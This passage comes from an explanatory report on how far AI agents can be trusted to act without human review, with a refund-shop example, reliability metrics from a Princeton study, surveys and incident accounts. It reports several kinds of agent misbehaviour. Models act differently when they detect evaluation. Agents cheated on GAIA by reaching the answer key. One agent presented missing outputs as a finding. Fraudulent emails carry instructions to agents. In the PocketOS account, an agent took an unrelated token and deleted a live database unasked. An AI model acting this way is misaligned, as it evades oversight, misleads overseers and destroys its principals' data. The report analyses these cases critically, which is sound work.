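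Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, also oppose full autonomy, but they define a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They say they do not oppose autonomous AI short of this. A refund agent that pays without asking is still pursuing the shop's goal. It would come closer to their definition if it decided that the shop should stop selling kettles and began cancelling orders.

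Much of their concern is about misaligned values, such as deception. They reject any date after which full autonomy would become acceptable, because some of their arguments have no time limit. But their definition of full autonomy already includes the absence of responsible oversight, so part of their conclusion is that such oversight ought to exist. This doesn't settle whether oversight must cover each act.

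*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) replies directly to Mitchell and colleagues and calls such concerns genuine. It defends agents that act within a delegated scope, use authenticated credentials and owe duties of loyalty to the people they act for. Mitchell and colleagues would probably class most of these agents as semi-autonomous, a category they think has a better balance of risk and benefit. Neither paper settles whether a narrowly limited refund agent needs a reviewer.

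### Can an agent earn its independence?

Shneiderman wants people to keep control of complex tasks, but he accepts that "effective and proven designs" for devices such as airbags and pacemakers can run with less human supervision. He adds that computers can take over more as the conditions of use become standardised, as in a lift shaft. An agent that handles emails from strangers works in much less uniform conditions.

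Shneiderman also describes Google Flu Trends, which was meant to predict flu outbreaks so that health officials could direct resources. It succeeded at first, but Google withdrew the website after two years. Its programmers had not anticipated changes in search algorithms, users' behaviour and society. A refund agent that worked well at first could also start to fail if the shop began selling furniture, which arrives in several parcels, or if the supplier replaced the underlying model.

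Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, propose that agents gain autonomy in four stages. An agent first makes recommendations, then shares decisions with people, then works alone in a restricted area under human review, and finally runs independently while people oversee policy. They model this on self-driving cars, where lane-keeping and automatic parking came before cars that need no driver. A person must approve and document every increase in autonomy, and spot checks continue afterwards. The shop might let its agent pay alone on single-item orders under £20, then allow a wider range of orders if the agent performs well for a few months.

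A later paper by the same authors, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), renames the final stage "governed autonomy". Its example is an agent that answers customers' emails, much like the shop's, but the paper states that this is neither a real deployment nor an empirical evaluation. The case for gradual promotion therefore still depends on the analogy with cars and the plausible idea that small steps limit the damage from a mistake.

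Results from the supervised stages can also be misleading. If a clerk corrects £70 to £40 before the money leaves, the payment record shows no error, but it reflects the combined performance of the agent and the clerk. To learn whether the agent is ready to work alone, the shop has to score what the agent proposed before the clerk corrected it.

Another argument for independence is that machines are steadier than people. Cheng and colleagues write that machines "do not suffer from fatigue, emotional fluctuation, or inconsistency", and may be more reliable than people at repetitive work. Mitchell and colleagues agree that mood, hunger and lack of sleep do not affect agents as they affect people, and say this could help in customer support. But they also cite research that found language models highly inconsistent.

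Consistent behaviour is valuable only if it is correct. An agent that always refunds the order total is consistent even when that amount is wrong. One agent can repeat a single mistake in every refund it handles, whereas ten clerks will make different mistakes, some of which their colleagues may spot.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls keeping a human in the loop "often impractical" because some decisions happen too quickly, as in chat applications with millions of users. Human bias and error can also compound the risks, and reviewers are prone to automation bias. The report still considers cooperation between people and AI important where wrong decisions can cause significant harm, and it warns that agents leave people fewer chances to intervene.

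The limits of human reviewers are not evidence of whether an agent deserves trust. If a shop's clerks cannot check 5,000 refunds a day, the shop could let the agent run without review, but it could also slow the agent down, narrow its job or not use it.

### Why a good record may not be enough

Trust is an attitude that people have, and trustworthiness means deserving it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that deceivers can attract trust while trustworthy people can fail to get it. When experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals more often, this shows that they trust it more, but it is only indirect evidence that the agent deserves their trust.

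The British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency* reports that O'Neill's test is to judge honesty, competence and reliability. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work written for the UK's national assessment of university research, adds that people should judge these in specific matters. By that standard, thousands of correct refunds on single-item orders are good evidence about how an agent handles those orders, but much weaker evidence about anything else it does.

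An overall success rate can hide this difference. Suppose one in 1,000 of the shop's emails, or five a day, comes from a fraudster and contains instructions to the model. If the agent obeys half of these and handles every other email correctly, its success rate is 99.95%. The shop might reasonably promote it based on that figure. The fraudsters would then send more of whatever worked, so these emails would no longer be rare.

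Waiting for rare cases is a slow way to learn how an agent handles them. An agent that falls for 1% of fraudulent emails has about a 5% chance of handling 300 in a row correctly, so the shop would need roughly 300 consecutive successes to be fairly confident that the agent's failure rate is below 1%. At five fraudulent emails a day, that takes 60 days, and somebody has to recognise and check every one. The shop can write its own fraudulent emails and run the test in an afternoon, but it will test only the tricks its staff can think of.

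An agent may also succeed in familiar conditions for the wrong reason, as the image classifier that relied on snow did. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that in some experiments they behaved differently when they had information that they were being evaluated. An agent's record under observation may therefore be a poor guide to how it acts when nobody is watching. Unannounced checks during ordinary work would give better evidence.

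### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

Ryan denies that AI can be trustworthy, with or without a supervisor. Philosophers have explained trust as a prediction of what someone will do, as confidence in their goodwill, or as an expectation that they will do what they ought to do and take responsibility if they don't. Ryan argues that AI can satisfy only the first account, which he regards as mere reliance. He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him but have no reason to trust him. On this view, customers can properly trust the shop and the people in it, but not the agent, however many refunds it handles successfully.

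*Keep Trusting* takes the opposing view that trust in AI and trust between people share a core but are distinct, so people can call an agent trustworthy without assuming it has goodwill. Measuring the agent more carefully would not resolve this dispute, because both sides could accept all the results and still disagree about what trust means.

Close supervision seems incompatible with trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home, then secretly follows the car all the way. The follower no longer seems to trust the driver. Similarly, a shop that checks every refund is not really trusting its agent. But the driver is equally dependable whether or not anyone follows, so the example is about trust rather than trustworthiness. Some precautions are compatible with trust, such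 as buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car, or capping an agent's daily refunds.

*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* instead treats trust as a quantity that is high when people rely on a system and either monitor it sparingly or are very confident in its reliability. A shop could measure trust in this sense by the minutes its staff spend checking every hundred refunds. It would need to find out separately whether they were checking too little.

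Other parts of the dispute are empirical. The shop can measure how often its agent fails on ordinary and unusual cases, how many errors its clerks catch, and whether the agent's results under supervision predict its results without it. Researchers could also test Mitchell and colleagues' central premise by varying an agent's supervision while keeping its tools and permissions fixed.

Suppose several managers agree that the agent makes one mistake in 10,000 refunds, that no clerk reviews its work, and that an outside auditor inspects the shop every year. A manager who equates trustworthiness with performance may be satisfied, and so may one who looks for outside checks. A manager who thinks somebody must answer for each decision will still object, especially on behalf of the customer whose valid claim the agent refused. More data on refunds would not change this manager's mind, because the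 objection is about what the shop owes its customers.

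## How reliable are agents when they work alone?

Developers usually sum up an agent's performance as a success rate, the share of test tasks it completes correctly. A shop can't know from that figure alone which refunds will go wrong. Suppose two refund agents each succeed 90% of the time. The first fails on every email about an order that came in two parcels, a tenth of the total, and handles the rest correctly. The second has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any email. If the customer with the cracked kettle sent the second agent the same message ten times, it would correctly refund £40 about nine times.

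The shop could not tell the two agents apart by counting mistakes, because each gets about 500 of 5,000 daily refunds wrong. Either agent would also have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of handling five randomly chosen emails correctly. But if the same one-parcel order came back five times, the first agent would get it right every time, while the second would have only a 59% chance of doing so, as it would with any other order.

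### Two ways to count repeated attempts

Two measures, pass@k and pass^k, capture this difference. For a single task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

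| | Agent that fails on a fixed tenth | Agent that fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |

The first measure suits work where someone can pick out a good attempt. A programmer can ask for five versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. But the refund agent pays on its first attempt, and hundreds of customers will each write to it about a single damaged item. The shop wants all of them to get the right amount, so pass^k is the closer measure.

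In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that failures on a fixed set of tasks are much easier to manage than random ones. The shop could send every two-parcel order to a clerk and let the first agent handle the rest without error, but no such rule would help with the second agent, because its failures are random.

Repeating the work can catch random failures. The shop could have the second agent work out each refund three times before paying, and pay only an amount that at least two attempts agree on. If the attempts fail independently, at least two of the three will be right 97% of the time. But the first agent would make the same mistake three times and pass the check. Real agents probably fall between the two, so a shop would need to run its own cases repeatedly to learn which remedy to use.

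### Measuring reliability separately from success

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, wanted measures that do more than repeat the success rate. They took four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power, car making and industrial process control:

- consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness: whether it copes with changed conditions
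- predictability: whether its confidence matches its results
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm that does

These measures are looser than NIST's definition of reliability as failure-free performance for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think nobody can yet apply that definition to agents. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. The requests it may receive have no fixed limits, and the software and data around it keep changing. The researchers offer their metrics as a first measurable step. In March 2026 they urged NIST, in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), to make reliability a separate evaluation objective alongside capability.

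Their main measure of consistency requires running each task several times. If the agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's outcome consistency is the average score across all tasks. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The formula measures only whether the agent repeats itself. Over many attempts, the refund agent with fixed failures would score 1 and the one with random failures 0.64.

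The paper's preprint had an error in this formula. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the original version overestimated how much pass-or-fail results vary. Any task with mixed results therefore scored 0 for consistency, even if the agent succeeded four times in five. This made agents look more erratic in the preprint than they were. The final version corrects the error and covers 15 models instead of 14.

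Consistency also covers the actions an agent takes and the resources it uses. Rabanser and colleagues compare the mix of actions in each pair of runs, and then their order. To score resource use, they divide the standard deviation of each resource, such as money or time, by its mean, average the results to get v, and score the agent e^(−v). The overall consistency score gives outcomes, actions and resource use equal weight.

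Robustness is scored separately for reworded prompts, faults in the agent's tools, and changes in data formats. Each score is the agent's success rate under the changed conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks as written and 72% of reworded ones scores 0.9 for prompt robustness. Because each score is a ratio, an agent that rarely succeeds can still get a high score.

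To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues have the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration measures whether these ratings match the actual success rate, so tasks rated 80 should succeed 80% of the time. They group tasks by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. They pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success got the higher rating. Random ratings would score about 0.5.

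An agent can be well calibrated without being much help to a reviewer. Suppose the refund agent reports 90% confidence on every case and gets 90% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a clerk with time to check 100 refunds choose which ones to check. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues use it as their overall score for predictability, calculated as 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

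The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Only the worst violation in each task counts, and its severity is 0.25 if low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on one task in 100 therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation on four tasks in 100. Most businesses would much prefer the second agent.

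Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They treat safety as a separate hard constraint because including it in the average would hide rare disasters. If an agent averaged 0.85 on the other three measures, adding a safety score of 0.99 would raise its overall score to 0.885, even if its one violation in 100 emptied the shop's account.

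### What the agents had to do

The study used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, which require steps such as browsing the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates customer service, which is much closer to the refund agent's job. A simulated customer makes a request, and the agent must follow a written policy while it changes bookings, cancels orders or issues refunds. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state.

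Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24. Some of the faulty tasks had wrong answers in the key, which makes a confident and correct agent look overconfident. Almost every model's predictability improved once the faulty tasks were removed.

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have no such setting, so they ran on their defaults. Results varied even at a temperature of zero. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how busy the servers are, can change a word and so change what the agent does next.

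To test robustness, the researchers had a language model write five paraphrases of each task, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. They also changed formats, for instance by turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM" or renaming a field in the database's replies. And they injected faults into 20% of the agents' tool calls, mostly timeouts, server errors and refusals due to too many requests.

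The fault test may have been easier than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software around the agent retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the experiment ran that way, only about 2% of calls would have reached the agent as failures. The test also didn't target the refund agent's most expensive fault, a connection that drops just after the money is sent.

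GPT-4o, another language model, assessed safety by checking the record of each run for rule violations. On τ-bench, these included changing a booking without permission, getting an amount of money wrong, failing to verify a customer's identity, and making exceptions to the policy under pressure.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The models date from March 2024 to May 2026. Over that period, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Most of the improvement was on τ-bench, with hardly any on GAIA. The dashboard's scores, which average the two benchmarks, cover a much wider range for accuracy than for reliability:

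| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Part of this contrast comes from the scales. An agent can fail nearly every task and still be consistent and robust, so even the weakest agent scores 0.69 for reliability. As a result, a real improvement in reliability looks small next to a jump in accuracy. The individual reliability measures are more informative.

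The agent with the highest overall reliability has an outcome consistency of 0.83. The formula for this score implies that between 18% and 27% of the agent's tasks did not end the same way on all five attempts. The least accurate agent scores almost as high, at 0.80, mostly because it fails consistently.

Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. For a refund, the order matters less than the outcome, but it can matter a lot if the agent sometimes pays before reading the policy. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs.

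Many models had more trouble with reworded instructions than with technical faults. Most of the leading models coped well with rewording on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA, probably because a slight misreading can start a completely different web search. The τ-bench result is more relevant to a refund agent, which has few possible actions, like the agents in that benchmark.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, but Rabanser and colleagues still found all the agents severely overconfident on τ-bench. Most agents' confidence on that benchmark predicted their successes no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of just 0.54.

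Having an agent pay refunds when it is sure and ask a clerk when it isn't works poorly if the agent is about as sure of its wrong decisions as its right ones. Suppose the agent gets 50 of 5,000 refunds wrong and sends the 500 it is least sure about to clerks. If its confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, the clerks will see about five of the 50, the same as if the 500 refunds had been chosen at random.

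The newest models also broke far fewer rules than the older ones. The best agent on the dashboard kept every rule on about 99% of tasks. At that rate, about 50 of 5,000 daily refunds would break at least one rule. Refunds for single damaged items may well be easier than the benchmark tasks, so the shop's violation rate could be much lower.

Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench across all the models. The judge's instructions for this rule list refunds larger than what the customer paid, credits of the wrong value and incorrect charges. The shop's £70 refund might not count as the first of these, since the customer paid £70 for the whole order. It would still fail a τ-bench-style test, because the database would show a refund of £70 instead of £40.

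Agents with safety scores close to 1 can still differ greatly in expected harm. The agent ranked first for reliability broke a rule on about 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.25, the lowest weight. The agent ranked second broke one on about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of about 0.53. Its expected harm per task was roughly six times as high, but the two agents' safety scores were 0.99 and 0.97.

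The severity weights are also lenient. The judge rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposed personal data as an example. But the formula counts those errors as medium and gives them half weight. The finding that most violations were of low or moderate severity is therefore less reassuring.

### How much weight can the results bear?

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They connected the models to tools in one way per benchmark, and the same model could have a different reliability profile with other software around it. The language model they used to judge safety can make mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The study also leaves out deliberate attacks, so it doesn't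 show how a refund agent would handle a fraudster's instructions.

The small sample is also a problem for a business. Five runs on 26 tasks make 130 attempts. Even if an agent got all of them right, its true failure rate could be about 2%, or 100 bad refunds a day at the shop. The uncertainty is actually greater, because five attempts at one task reveal less than attempts at five different tasks. A study of this size is large enough to compare models, but too small to distinguish an agent that fails once in 500 refunds from one that fails once in 5,000.

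The agents had also found ways to cheat on GAIA. In some runs they visited a website that hosted the answers, and they could also open a folder containing the answer key. Princeton University blocked access to both for the final version, which is another reason not to rely on scores from the preprint.

A more basic objection is that measuring reliability separately is unnecessary because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks, and that benchmarks get harder as models improve. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways.

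The dashboard results partly support both sides. Capability and reliability seem to rise together to some extent, since the four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable and have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, between 0.81 and 0.87. But the most reliable agent is the least accurate of those four, at 74.6%. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

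The objection also becomes stronger as accuracy gets very high. An agent that fails at random on 1% of attempts will get a task right five times running 95% of the time, and one that fails on 0.1% will do so 99.5% of the time. At that point the shop's main concern would be what the remaining failures cost. The shop could tolerate five wrong refunds a day if each were £30 too high, but not if one of them sent £70,000.

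A second objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should give different answers each time, and an agent that can take several routes may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users drop or reweight the measures that don't suit their work. The refund shop could reasonably ignore small differences in the order of steps, but it would find it harder to explain why two customers with identical broken kettles got different answers.

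The same model's reliability also varies by task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, and overall reliability scores of 0.89 and 0.79 respectively. A supplier who quotes a single score for a model leaves out which task the model was doing.

### Business tasks and current models

The newest model in the Princeton study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in May 2026. The results predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which may be more consistent. Tests of business work include more recent models, but they mostly report success rates rather than the Princeton measures.

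EnterpriseOps-Gym tests agents in working enterprise systems on jobs with many connected steps. The jobs cover eight areas, including personnel, IT support and customer service. Like τ-bench, it checks the final state of the databases. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched its version in July, Claude Fable 5 led with 51%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 50% and GPT-5.5 with 47%. These results also predate today's models, but they show that agents were far from running such processes alone only a few months ago.

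ORGWorld is a more recent and more demanding test, in which agents work through simulated nine-hour days with changing responsibilities and company rules to follow. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the other 16 models completed less than 20%.

The gap between the top model and the rest matters to a company that picks a cheaper model for its agent. Even Fable 5.2, which had the best result, would have only about a one-in-six chance of completing five workdays drawn at random from days like those in the test. We can't tell from the success rate whether it would fail on the same days if it tried them again.

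A simulated workday is harder than handling a series of refunds because the agent has to keep track of several duties and sometimes hold back. *CoworkerBench* (2026), another test of agents in a simulated organisation, has a task in which a financial analyst owes the finance chief a board presentation by 16:00. An agent fails one of the task's nine checks if it answers "Most likely yes" when pushed at 09:45. A refund agent needs similar restraint when a customer demands to know whether the money is coming and the payment service has returned only an error.

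*AutoBuddy* (2026) tests whether agents can find work for themselves in a simulated company with customer-support, sales and finance tools. It checks whether the final state of each relevant record matches what the company's rules require, and whether the right information reached the right people. The shop's agent has less to discover because an email starts each case, but an agent responsible for keeping customers happy would have to notice a late parcel before anybody complained.

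All of these tests rely on invented companies, and many use language models to play the people in them. If a simulated customer omits a detail the agent needs, the agent may fail without having made a mistake. *CoworkerBench* compares how benchmarks handle this problem, including whether they measure how often simulated people depart from their instructions and whether they repeat runs. ORGWorld uses behaviour its developers scripted in advance, which makes the test more repeatable but probably less like dealing with real customers.

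Tests based on real work avoid some of these problems. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and data analysis, and has people judge whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. This result also predates the current models, and refunds need much less skill than architecture. Because the success rate has risen so quickly, it is worth checking the date of any claim about what agents can't do.

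Epoch AI's November 2026 test on its own work covered current models, and none of the six tested met the standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. A high rank on such an index is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a particular company's work unaided.

In the previous round, in October, the earlier versions Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that the agents' work satisfied 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

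In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A refund agent that checks its own work could make a similar mistake if it took a broken order search as proof that the customer had never bought the item.

Hong and colleagues found that agents did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Epoch can redo a bad chart, but the shop may never recover money refunded by mistake.

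## What happens when companies run agents with little oversight?

Benchmarks measure how often agents make mistakes in simulated companies. In a live system, the damage also depends on whether anyone is monitoring the agent and which of its actions they can undo. Nobody has complete data on how closely companies supervise their agents, and the partial figures vary widely.

### Few shared designs wait for approval

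The four refund designs came from n8n, an automation platform where users publish workflows for others to copy. Tang and colleagues collected 6,003 of these workflows that use a language model. n8n stores each workflow as a chart of connected steps, so software can trace where the model's output goes. The researchers followed the connections for up to six steps from each use of a model to check whether the output could reach an outside service, such as email, a messaging app or a database, and which steps came in between.

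| Between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, formatting or other workflow logic | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| A person's approval | 167 | 2.8% |
| No outside action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| Could not be traced | 372 | 6.2% |

Excluding the last two rows, 3.9% of the workflows where the model's output can reach an outside action include human approval. This figure can overstate oversight because a workflow counts as human-approved if even one path has an approval step, even when its other paths have none. It can also understate oversight because the software recognised only clear signs of approval, such as a purpose-built approval step or the phrase "wait for approval", and may have missed homemade arrangements.

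The largest group is hard to interpret because it would include both a rule that blocks refunds over £100 and a step that only puts the model's text into the right format.

Only about 30% of the workflows also had some built-in error handling, and Tang and colleagues could connect it to the model's output in only 11%. Workflow designers mostly chose settings that continue the workflow after an error or retry the failed step. The researchers found 1,854 retry settings but only 111 steps that stop the workflow with an error and 100 that start a separate error routine.

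The popular settings could do more harm than no settings for the refund agent, because an automatic retry can pay a customer twice and continuing after a failed payment sends a false confirmation.

One of the more careful templates handles invoices. Someone uploads an invoice to the messaging app Slack, software turns the image into text, and a Claude model picks out the supplier and the amounts. Ordinary code then repairs the formatting, sets duplicates aside and compares the invoice with existing records. A person reviews unclear cases and marks the invoice as paid or unpaid or archives it. But Tang and colleagues point out that these checks don't fully compare the model's figures with the original invoice. A wrong amount can pass if the record is well formatted, just as a £70 refund passes a rule that only checks whether the order was worth £70.

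The study covers workflow designs, not live runs, so it can't show how often anyone used a workflow or what went wrong. Public templates include many tutorials and demonstrations, and a company that copies one may add its own approval step. Many of the workflows also barely qualify as agents. Generating text was the most common main task, at 31% of workflows, while planning or carrying out several steps was the main task in 17%. The study counts a model as acting directly even if it only posts a daily sales summary to a company's chat, and few people would want to approve every summary. The results are good evidence that template builders rarely include approval steps, but weak evidence about how companies handle payments.

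### Usage data and surveys

Anthropic's finding that 73% of its customers' tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop doesn't necessarily contradict the n8n study, because Tang and colleagues counted each design once, while Anthropic counted every call. In Anthropic's figures, a programming session with 300 file edits counts 300 times as much as a single refund payment. Customer service, finance and online retail each made up at most a few per cent of the calls.

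Anthropic also looked for any human involvement, not just approval. When its researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, they found that some indicated human involvement where there was none, so they treat their estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

In Claude Code, experienced users skip approvals more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more. Some of this shift may come from the default settings, because every user starts with approvals switched on. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't measure how many mistakes users missed.

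Claude Code can also stop to ask the user a question, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking only works if somebody is there to answer. A refund agent that runs overnight would need a queue for its questions and a clerk to answer them in the morning.

Surveys suggest that human review is declining, but the companies that commission them often sell products to address the problem. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports survey results from JumpCloud, which sells software for managing access to company systems. Within six months, the share of organisations that required a person to review high-risk actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25%, while the share that let agents take such actions without human involvement rose from 11% to 26%. The most common arrangement, at 44%, was to have software check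 the agent's work afterwards.

Krishna gives no sample size and doesn't say whether the same organisations answered both times. If each round had 100 respondents drawn at random, the margin of error on the change would be about 13 percentage points, nearly as large as the 15-point fall. With 1,000 in each round, it would be about 4 points, and the fall would be hard to attribute to chance.

A survey of chief information officers (CIOs) led to a more alarming headline in TechRadar, Cawley's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (2026). The Harris Poll conducted the survey for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. The survey covered 685 CIOs in eight countries, according to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026). In the UK, 53% of CIOs said they had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the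 business or its customers, compared with 31% overall.

"Rogue" is a strong word for this, since an agent that refunds £70 instead of £40 would qualify by breaking company policy and costing the business money. The UK figure may also come from a small sample. An earlier Dataiku poll of 600 CIOs included only 75 from the UK, according to MSP Channel's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control*. If the newer poll included a similar number, the 53% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The UK would still be above the average, though perhaps by less than the headline figures suggest.

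Only 49% of the UK CIOs in the same survey could produce an audit trail of what an agent had done, and 68% said it would take more than 24 hours to detect a malicious agent. At the shop, a day's delay means 5,000 refunds. The lack of audit trails also means that many CIOs had incomplete records when they answered the question about broken policies.

Other polls give higher numbers for what sounds like the same problem. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA, and *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* (Kelly, 2026) gives a figure from the software company ServiceNow. A security incident, an action out of scope and a breach of policy are different events, so the percentages don't show a trend or contradict each other.

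These polls count firms that have had at least one incident, and this share can be high even if agents rarely fail. Suppose only one refund in a million leads to an incident worth reporting. At 5,000 refunds a day, the shop handles about 1.8 million a year, which gives it an 84% chance of at least one such incident. Most shops like this one would therefore report an incident in a poll, and the share would not be much higher if the agents failed ten times as often.

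### How PocketOS lost its database

Individual cases can show how a failure happened, which surveys can't. One of the most fully described is that of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April 2026, events went as follows:

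1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system that PocketOS used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the access details it had did not match those the system expected.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
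3. It needed a key to do this, so it searched for one and found an access token in a file that had nothing to do with the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. It also had the power to delete volumes.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion command. The volume held the live database, and Railway's software deleted it without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.
5. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they disappeared too. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

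The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this as a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for an action whether or not it is the real one. The deletion command is better evidence. The list does show that written instructions did not stop the agent. Crane says the listed rules were consistent with Cursor's own rules and those PocketOS had set for the project, and he concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

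Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explaining that Railway keeps its own copies elsewhere in case of disaster, in addition to the backups that customers set up. Abdelwahab says the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen.

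Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane says that customers could not limit what a token did, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a stake in the dispute, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway wants to keep its customers. But they agree that the token could do far more than it needed to, and that Railway's API deleted the volume immediately. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

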